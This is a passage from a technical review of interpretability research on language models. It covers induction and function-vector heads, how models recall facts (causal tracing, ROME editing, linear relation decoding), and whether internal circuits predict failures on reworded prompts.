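| The previous-token head, and three heads that attend to copies of the current token, run unchanged | 91% |
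| Those three heads count as attending only to the current token | 86% |
| The same, plus some exceptions in how the previous-token head behaves | 89% |

The fourth explanation recovers the most but is the least specific, because it leaves four first-layer heads as they are. The last two describe more of what those heads do but recover a few points less. In one of the exceptions, the previous-token head partly skips over the apostrophe in "I've", which takes up two tokens, and attends to "I".

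It makes sense that a head needs the last three tokens in natural text. When a sequence of 50 random tokens is repeated, the current token has usually appeared only once before, so matching it alone is enough to find the right place to copy from. In a news article, "the" may have appeared twenty times, and a head that matched only "the" would have twenty places to copy from. Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported something similar in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Replacing an induction head's attention with simple one-token matching recovered about 65% of the loss in two-layer models, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

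These results support the general idea more strongly than the 35% alone does. The induction heads clearly help on web text, and they do copy. The explanation fails mostly on how the heads choose where to copy from, which random tokens barely test. But the researchers scored only predictions where copying was likely to help, and they say the explanations recover less when scored on all tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model, but notes that larger models use a more complex mechanism.

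### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning more commonly has a narrower meaning, few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples and the model has to solve a new one in the same way. Copying B after A looks like a simple version of this.

Crosbie and Shutova tested whether induction heads matter for few-shot learning in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix-matching score with average outputs, then did the same to random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to give one label to fruit-animal word pairs and another to furniture-profession pairs. The test pair never matched an example pair word for word, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a matching example.

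Accuracy for Llama-3-8B with ten examples was as follows, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Task | Full model | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair of letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letter followed by repeats (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

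The same ablations also reduced the benefit of examples on most ordinary language tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, ablating 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the improvement from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Hate-speech detection was the exception for Llama-3-8B. Results for InternLM2-20B were similar, with smaller drops in accuracy.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This often hurt performance almost as much as ablating the heads, which suggests that the heads' effect depends on this attention pattern.

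Yin and Steinhardt came to a different conclusion with 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then substituted that average for the head's output on prompts with shuffled example answers, which no longer demonstrate the task. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

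The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But function-vector heads also had high induction scores, usually around the 90th to 95th percentile, and induction heads had high function-vector scores. A researcher who ablates heads by induction score may therefore remove heads that matter for another reason.

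When Yin and Steinhardt chose heads to ablate by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. Crosbie and Shutova had found the same. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablation but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than one billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating either kind had similar effects.

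The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other directly. Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function-vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may have been function-vector heads. Their blocking experiment doesn't settle this, because it also cut off attention to the labels in the examples, which function-vector heads might need too. Yin and Steinhardt's method can't show what the heads that score highly on both measures are doing, and these could use prefix matching to help work out the task.

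Yin and Steinhardt also repeated Olsson and colleagues' measurement, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, though by less in larger models. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads. Much of the disagreement about "in-context learning" therefore comes from using the term for two different abilities.

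A later study, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), suggests that both kinds of head matter at different points in a text. It compares a standard model with one whose depth grew during training and one that reuses some of its layers. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did. But on long texts, the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position, and in the two modified models it eventually exceeded the damage from ablating function-vector heads.

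### Copying words and copying tokens

Random tokens also differ from natural text in that they don't form words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how a model copies a word of several tokens, such as "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Some heads, which they call token induction heads, attend to the next token to copy, "window". Others, which they call concept induction heads, attend to the end of the word, "ane", where the model tends to store information about the whole word.

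To find concept heads, they patched each head's output from a prompt where a word was about to repeat into one where it wasn't, and checked whether the word's second token, the token after next, became more likely. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word. Patching heads that copied random tokens raised it by at most a third as much as patching concept heads did. In all four models tested, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best concept heads and the best token-copying heads were mostly different heads.

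Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group of heads in Llama-2-7b and gave the model lists of ten words to copy, translate or otherwise transform. Without the top token heads, the model failed to copy nonsense tokens but could still translate. When the top concept heads were ablated instead, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense tokens. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either group of heads can do it. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but ablating the token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b.

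After 32 token heads were ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. It turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, also with 32 token heads ablated, was asked to copy a Python loop and wrote a one-line version that does the same thing.

A search using only random tokens would miss most concept heads, although they do much of the copying in meaningful text. Olsson and colleagues report many induction heads that can translate, though they show only one in detail. Feucht and colleagues' tests cast doubt on the suggestion that the same heads copy random tokens and translate, because translation depended mainly on other heads. A few heads did attend both to the next token and to the end of the word, so the two groups overlap.

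The label can also become inaccurate as training continues. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b copied single tokens earlier in training, although this was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but they found no induction heads that began as function-vector heads.

### Heads that match the pattern but don't cause the behavior

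Even on random tokens, a high prefix-matching score doesn't show that the model depends on a head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for the best heads in eight small open models, against about 0.011 by chance. Ablating the best head significantly hurt copying in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70m, ablating the MLP in the same layer did more damage than ablating the head. Other induction heads may make up for the loss of one, as the backup name movers do in the indirect-object circuit.

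*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect them, then measured how much better the model predicted random tokens the second time they appeared. The five heads that behaved like induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of that improvement. Other heads in the same group contributed to the rest, although ablating any one of them had almost no effect.

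Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested attention patterns on harder tasks in three models with about one billion active parameters. On indirect-object prompts, Xu used random-token tests to pick out previous-token and induction heads, and picked out candidate name movers and S-inhibition heads by where they attended in the sentence. Ablating each group changed accuracy, in percentage points, as follows:

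| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that two of the induction heads in their circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, were among the five heads that scored highest on random tokens. In Xu's models, the heads that pass the equivalent test hardly matter for the same task. So a researcher can't infer from a high induction score that a head takes part in a given behavior, even if high-scoring heads did in another model.

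In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose by 7 points when Xu ablated the heads that look like name movers. That gain could be noise, because ablating random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The heads do have some effect, though, because ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model then slightly preferred the wrong name.

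Some heads that match a pattern reduce accuracy. In another task, the prompt says where two people live and then asks about one of them. Xu chose the five heads in Pythia 1B that seemed to attend most to the right city, and ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Ablating any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 percentage points. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and all five attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, so the test had probably picked out heads with little connection to the task.

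The exact numbers are uncertain. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of indirect-object prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar ones. This gap suggests a problem with how at least that model was tested. The three larger models preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts, so the comparison between them is less doubtful, though it uses only one trained copy of each.

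### Copy suppression

In their indirect-object study, Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name, which looks like a mistake if the head's function is to help with that task. They also noticed that it lowers the score of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied this head on the kind of web text that GPT-2 was trained on and described both results as a single behavior, which they called copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its score. This keeps the model from being too confident that words will repeat. On an indirect-object prompt, the earlier layers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the score of "Mary".

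The copy suppression description fits the narrow prompts because they are special cases of the text on which the researchers developed it. Generalizing from narrow prompts to broader text is harder, since a description like "lowers the score of the indirect object" doesn't apply to sentences without one. Copy suppression may also be an unusually easy case, because most heads in GPT-2 small seem to do several unrelated things, which one description wouldn't cover even if it were developed on a broad dataset.

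## Factual recall across relations, subjects and phrasings

An induction head copies something already in the prompt, but to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to produce a word that the prompt doesn't contain. Researchers call this factual recall and split each fact into a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in the city of) and an attribute (Paris). The standard explanation of factual recall is based on short English statements, usually with the subject before the relation.

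### The standard account

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. They then patched the clean vectors back in one at a time.

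Vectors just before the output mattered, as expected, but so did middle-layer vectors at the subject's last token. Restoring the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored information about the subject and add it to the vector at that token, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

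Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information about the relation reaches the last position. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly, and stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions for several layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect coming from earlier layers.

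They also listed the 50 tokens most strongly associated with the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Canceling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while canceling attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

In the resulting account, early MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token, attention carries the relation to the last position, and attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right attribute. This extraction is selective, because the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. The account covers questions that take one step of recall, unlike a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

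The two studies differ on which parts of the model store the fact. Meng and colleagues point to middle-layer MLPs, whereas Geva and colleagues give a larger role to lower MLPs and attention heads. When an attention layer extracted the answer, at least one head's weights were enough to link the subject to the attribute in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In nearly a third of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the answer was not the top token in any attention layer's output, so the extraction step wasn't visible.

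### Several partial mechanisms

The extractions may be missing partly because no single layer has to find the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models add up the outputs of several mechanisms, each often too weak to do the task alone. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts covering ten relations, all with the subject first, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

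Because the model's final vector is a sum of what each component wrote, they could estimate how much each head directly raised the score of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it attended to, and found four mechanisms at the last position:

| Mechanism | Reads from | What it raises after "The Colosseum is in the country of" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
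| Relation heads | The relation | Many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both kinds of answer |
| MLPs | Mostly unclear | Many countries |

"Italy" ranks first because it is the only answer supported by both the subject and the relation. The runners-up are the kind of mistakes one would expect from such a sum. "Albania", second among all tokens, is a country unconnected to the Colosseum, and "Rome", third, is connected to the Colosseum but isn't a country. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the order is "France", "Belgium", "Paris".

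Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could give one point for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3, then answer yes if the total is above 1.5. It would correctly answer yes for 12, which gets two points, and no for 9, which gets one, although neither rule tests for divisibility by 6.

This changes the last step of the account by Geva and colleagues, in which a query picks out the requested attribute. Subject heads raise the same attributes regardless of which one the prompt requests. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads barely depend on the subject, and patching the strongest ones didn't reduce performance on average, though preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

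The choice of measurement could have hidden these heads. A relation head mostly raises the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" equally, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. For the same reason, the indirect-object circuit leaves out the components that choose the type of answer.

The evidence for four separate mechanisms is good, but the boundaries between them aren't sharp. A head counts as a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute at least ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens do, averaged over prompts with the same relation. Chughtai and colleagues call such cutoffs somewhat arbitrary and don't attempt to quantify each mechanism's importance. They found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but tested only two relations in those models.

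### Changing the relation

The individual heads involved vary between relations, even if the mechanisms are the same. In Pythia-2.8B, head 13.31 helps with both sports and countries, while head 22.17 extracts "basketball" but no other sport. A circuit found using only prompts about basketball players would probably include head 22.17, which should help little on prompts about tennis players.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula could replace the extraction step for a whole relation. If s is the vector for a subject such as Miles Davis, taken from an intermediate layer, the formula predicts the model's final vector as

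answer vector ≈ β × W × s + b

W is a matrix that describes how the final vector changes when the subject's vector changes slightly. For each relation, the researchers computed W from eight example facts and averaged the results. The vector b is an average offset, and β is a constant, set once per model, that corrects for W underestimating the size of the change. If the formula works for "plays the instrument", it should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that predicts "trumpet", and the vector for a tuba player into one that predicts "tuba".

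They tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using subjects that had not been used to build it. For 48% of the relations, it gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They call this rate of agreement faithfulness, but measuring it involves no ablation, so it isn't comparable with the faithfulness of a circuit.

The formula failed badly for some relations that the model handles well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The formula did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

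To check that the model uses something like the formula, they ran it backward to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the formula would give "guitar". They then made that change inside GPT-J and checked whether the model predicted "guitar". Across relations, the success of these edits correlated at 0.84 with the formula's accuracy when the settings for each relation were chosen to make the edits work best. For almost all relations, the edits worked more often than the formula predicted the answer, so the formula may be partly right even where it predicts poorly.

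The 48% depends on which relations the dataset includes, so it isn't an estimate of how much of a model's knowledge is linear. For a relation that fails the test, information could still travel the same route from the subject to the last position, with a more complicated calculation at the end. But someone who had tested only sports and instruments could easily have concluded that GPT-J decodes all facts linearly.

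### Changing the subject

Many names consist of several tokens. "Pietro Mennea", an Italian sprinter, splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which identifies him on its own. When Geva and colleagues let the prompt's last position attend to only one of the subject's tokens, GPT-2 XL's predictions usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last. Otherwise, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%. The subject's last token is the first position with access to the whole name. The result also fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that models store information about a whole word at its last token.

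The role of early attention in factual recall seems to differ between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to Meng and colleagues' study, found that attention in GPT-J's earliest layers has a strong effect at the subject's last token, unlike in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J probably uses this attention to recognize names made of several tokens. Freezing attention at that position didn't change the rest of the pattern, so recall itself still seems to depend on MLPs.

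There is much less evidence on obscure subjects, because most of these studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. GPT-J correctly completed 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, so the analysis excluded about half of them. The remaining facts probably favor well-known subjects. The standard account therefore describes successful recall, and may not apply to subjects about which the model has learned little.

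*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses prompts that contradict what a model has learned, for example by pairing Poland with London, and tests whether the model gives the memorized answer or the one in the prompt. Earlier experiments had found that models give the memorized answer more often when the country is more frequent. In tests on more models, the effect of frequency varied. These tests measured only the answers, so they can't show whether models use different heads for rare subjects, but they are a reason not to assume that one model's treatment of familiar subjects carries over to another.

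### Changing the wording

Word order matters because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model processes the subject before the words that specify which fact to recall. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the model could in principle retrieve the capital at the "France" token without first collecting other facts about France.

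Geva and colleagues compared prompts where the subject came first with prompts where the relation came first, and found that information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers in both. Blocking the relation hurt predictions more, and across more layers, when it came first. They attribute this to a quirk of GPT models, in which blocking the first token of a prompt hurts predictions whatever that token is. When they left the first token unblocked, the separate peaks for relation and subject remained, but the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%.

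This test can't rule out a change in the route that information takes through the model, because it blocks only attention from the last position. If the subject's token already contains information about the relation, the subject and relation information reach the last position together and both look like subject information.

A later study, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), found a route of this kind for facts that change over time, such as which team a player belongs to. It identifies two routes by which a year in the prompt affects the answer. One runs through the subject's tokens, so it exists only when the year comes before the subject. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one English dataset and one prompt format. It didn't test the opposite order, because moving the year after the subject either changes the sentence's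 construction or makes it unnatural in English, and odd wording could then be the cause of any change in route.

The claim that the relation arrives before the subject has held up better. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measures the layers at which the relation and the subject begin to control the model's output from the last position. The relation came first in four model architectures and eight families of prompts, which included recalling facts, changing verbs to the past tense and making nouns plural. The prompts were tightly controlled, so the result extends the finding to new tasks more than to natural text.

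Hernandez and colleagues changed the wording more drastically by deleting the relation. Their examples read "LeBron James basketball" instead of "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball", followed by other athletes and their sports. With the full sentences, the linear formula worked on GPT-J's subject vectors up to about layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Without the relation words, it kept improving in later layers. They suggest that a token's vector first describes the subject and later switches to predicting the next word, which is the sport in the shortened examples but "plays" in the full sentences. If so, the best layer to look for a fact depends on what comes after the subject.

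They also tried to mislead GPT-J with prompts that, for example, stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The linear formula, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time. So the subject's token often still held the right fact when the prompt led the model to a different answer. An explanation of how the model enriches the subject can therefore be correct on prompts where it fails to predict the model's output.

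*Memory vs. Context?* reports that rephrasing a question or adding unrelated prose can substantially change how much a model relies on memorized facts. Chughtai and colleagues leave open whether the heads they found also handle paraphrases.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated Geva and colleagues' blocking experiment in other languages, with the relation words marked by hand. Blocking either the subject or the relation caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. This is good evidence that information moves at a similar depth across languages, but the experiment blocks whole layers, so it doesn't show whether the same heads move it. Recall also improved in every language when the prompt included five solved examples, so at least some of the errors on prompts without examples don't come from missing knowledge.

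### Editing a fact as a test of where it is

If a researcher knows where a model stores a fact, editing that location should change the fact the model recalls, however the prompt is worded. Meng and colleagues used this to test their explanation. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table. The key k is the activation inside the MLP at the subject's last token, and the method chooses a value v that makes the model give a new answer. It then finds a matrix W′ with W′k = v that changes the results for other keys as little as possible.

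They used ROME to insert thousands of false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often the model preferred the false answer to the true one, and how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect:

| Model | False answer, original wording | False answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
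| GPT-2 XL before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL after editing | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J after editing | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The edits still work on reworded prompts, but less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 97.9 points on the original wording and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

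The paraphrases are also an easier test than they appear, because they keep the subject's name unchanged. Words after the subject can't affect its vector, so rewording them doesn't change the edited lookup. Text before the subject can affect the vector, and the paraphrases include some unrelated text there, but ROME averages the key over 50 random openings to account for this. The scores mainly show that later layers can still retrieve the new attribute when the relation is worded differently.

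Meng and colleagues note that an edit to a fact does not carry over to the reversed sentence, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" each need their own edit. Chughtai and colleagues connect this kind of asymmetry to the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A", though they describe their evidence for the connection as indirect. The heads they found extract B from A but cannot extract A from B.

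Meng and colleagues also found that edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, the location that causal tracing had identified on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this match holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

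Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The pattern also held when they scored the edits on paraphrases.

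They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the model normally gets the answer there. They still credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Their experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they warn that larger models may behave differently.

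### The route and the parts that carry the fact

The rough route that information takes is the most stable part of the account. Across the models and languages tested, the subject's last token gathers facts about the subject, and attention brings information about the relation and the subject to the last position. Some of this follows from the models' design, because only attention can move information between positions, a name is complete only at its last token, and the model has to predict the answer from the last position. Finding the same rough route on new prompts is therefore weak support for the explanation.

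The finding that the relation arrives before the subject is more informative, because a model could collect the subject first or both together. The finding that MLPs do most of the subject enrichment is too. The evidence for the order now covers several architectures and tasks, but the evidence on enrichment comes mainly from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

The parts that carry a fact change much more readily. The layer with the strongest tracing effect in GPT-J varies from fact to fact, some heads serve a single answer, and a linear formula can replace the extraction step in about half the relations tested. A circuit found on capital cities would probably identify the right token positions for a question about chief executives, but there is little reason to expect the same heads to supply the name.

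## Predicting behavior on new prompts from internal structure

A researcher might be able to predict a wrong answer by seeing that a new prompt engages different parts of the model than the discovery prompts did. This would be useful even without a full explanation of either mechanism, as long as it outperformed predictions that are easier to compute. One of these uses the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens and is often higher when the model is about to make a mistake.

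### The same sums in numerals and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on addition and subtraction in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They used 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which had not been trained further to follow instructions. Each model received the same 2,000 problems in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals").

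To find the circuit, they paired each problem with a version that flips the signs, such as "44 − 22 =". They measured how strongly the model's output favors its answer to the original over its answer to the flipped version, scaled so that the flipped prompt scores 0 and the original scores 1. They then ranked each MLP neuron at the last position by its estimated effect on this score, using attribution patching, which works like edge attribution patching but on neurons. Because the score compares the model's own two answers, the method works without an answer key, even when the model is wrong.

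The numeral circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on numeral problems. It leaves out attention heads and connections, so it describes much less of the model than the indirect-object circuit does.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | 1 | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
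| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English and numeral circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. For Italian, the figure is about 13%. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The three languages came in the same order in every model, but anything that makes Italian number words harder for a model could produce this order. The correlations across models are more informative, though they come from 13 models, including four sizes of Qwen-3. Larger models might also have higher accuracy and higher overlap for separate reasons.

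### Engaging the circuit without getting the answer

To predict individual answers, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the numeral circuit's neurons on each problem, a sum they call the problem's loading on the circuit. Problems answered correctly had significantly higher loading in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations between loading and correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness.

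When loading was low, accuracy was close to zero. As loading rose, accuracy improved, but the outcome also became harder to predict. This makes sense if the circuit is only one of several steps. A model that misread "ventidue" (22) as 23 could run its addition circuit correctly and still give the wrong sum.

Failure is easier to predict than success partly because these models fail so often. The median model gets 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so predicting failure every time would usually be right. To remove this effect, the researchers drew samples from Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers were correct in every format. Loading still correlated with correctness at 0.30 to 0.38 in the three languages. Loading therefore helps predict correctness beyond what the failure rate explains, but these correlations don't show whether low loading still means almost certain failure in a model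 that usually succeeds.

The method also skips problems where the model gives the same answer to the original and the flipped version. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the skipped problems probably include many failures.

Two further tests support the link between the circuit and the answers. Patching the numeral circuit's activations from the original prompt into the flipped one restored the original preference more fully on problems that the model had solved. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and the correlation between recovery and correctness was much weaker for random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit built only from numeral problems that the model got wrong didn't predict correctness on problems written in words, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. That circuit came from 400 problems and the one built from correct answers came from 1,600,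 so part of the difference could be noise.

They compared loading with simpler predictors only in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of the variation in correctness that each accounts for:

| Format | Loading | Entropy of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading added some predictive information beyond entropy in all three languages. It also did at least as well as two probes, simple classifiers the researchers trained on the model's activations to predict whether it would get numeral problems right. But entropy was the better predictor in Spanish and Italian, and it takes only one run of the model. Loading takes two runs, a gradient computation and a flipped version of the prompt, which a researcher can write only after recognizing that the prompt is a sum.

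De Varda and colleagues also acknowledge that shared neurons don't show a shared algorithm, and that they have no theory of when the relationship should hold.

### Circuits that change between versions of a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared a model's circuits across versions of one task. Sun scored every edge by how much ablating it changes performance, rather than keeping or dropping edges, and then measured the rank correlation between the scores for two versions. A correlation of 1 means that both versions rank the edges in the same order.

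Sun studied 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2 2B, with one to eight digits in each number. Grouping the kinds whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or more gave roughly five families. Problems with a much longer first number were in a different family from those with a much longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum.

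A second experiment, on logical expressions, shows why a change of circuit isn't enough to predict failure. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, but in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it changed the circuit, and accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, since "not False and False" is false but "not (False and False)" is true. The circuit changed here too, but accuracy stayed about the same. To predict which case would fail, a researcher would also need to know whether the prompts with and without parentheses call for the same computation.

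Sun didn't compare these results with confidence or entropy, so we don't know how much the circuits add beyond them. Computing the edge scores also requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from mechanisms that earlier studies had identified, mostly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the indirect-object task, the mechanism includes a variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name. They trained a method to find the directions in the model's vectors that hold this variable, by checking that copying the values along those directions from one prompt to another changed the answer as expected.

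Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from a new prompt into several older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the variable's value is "first name", the model should now answer each older prompt with the first name in that prompt. The more reliably this happens, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

They tested the method on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompts that lowered accuracy but left the task the same. The measure was AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows five of the ten settings, one from each task, with the best of the four confidence scores for each:

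| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, with Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range, with a new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city, with labels in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
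| Multiple-choice questions, with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

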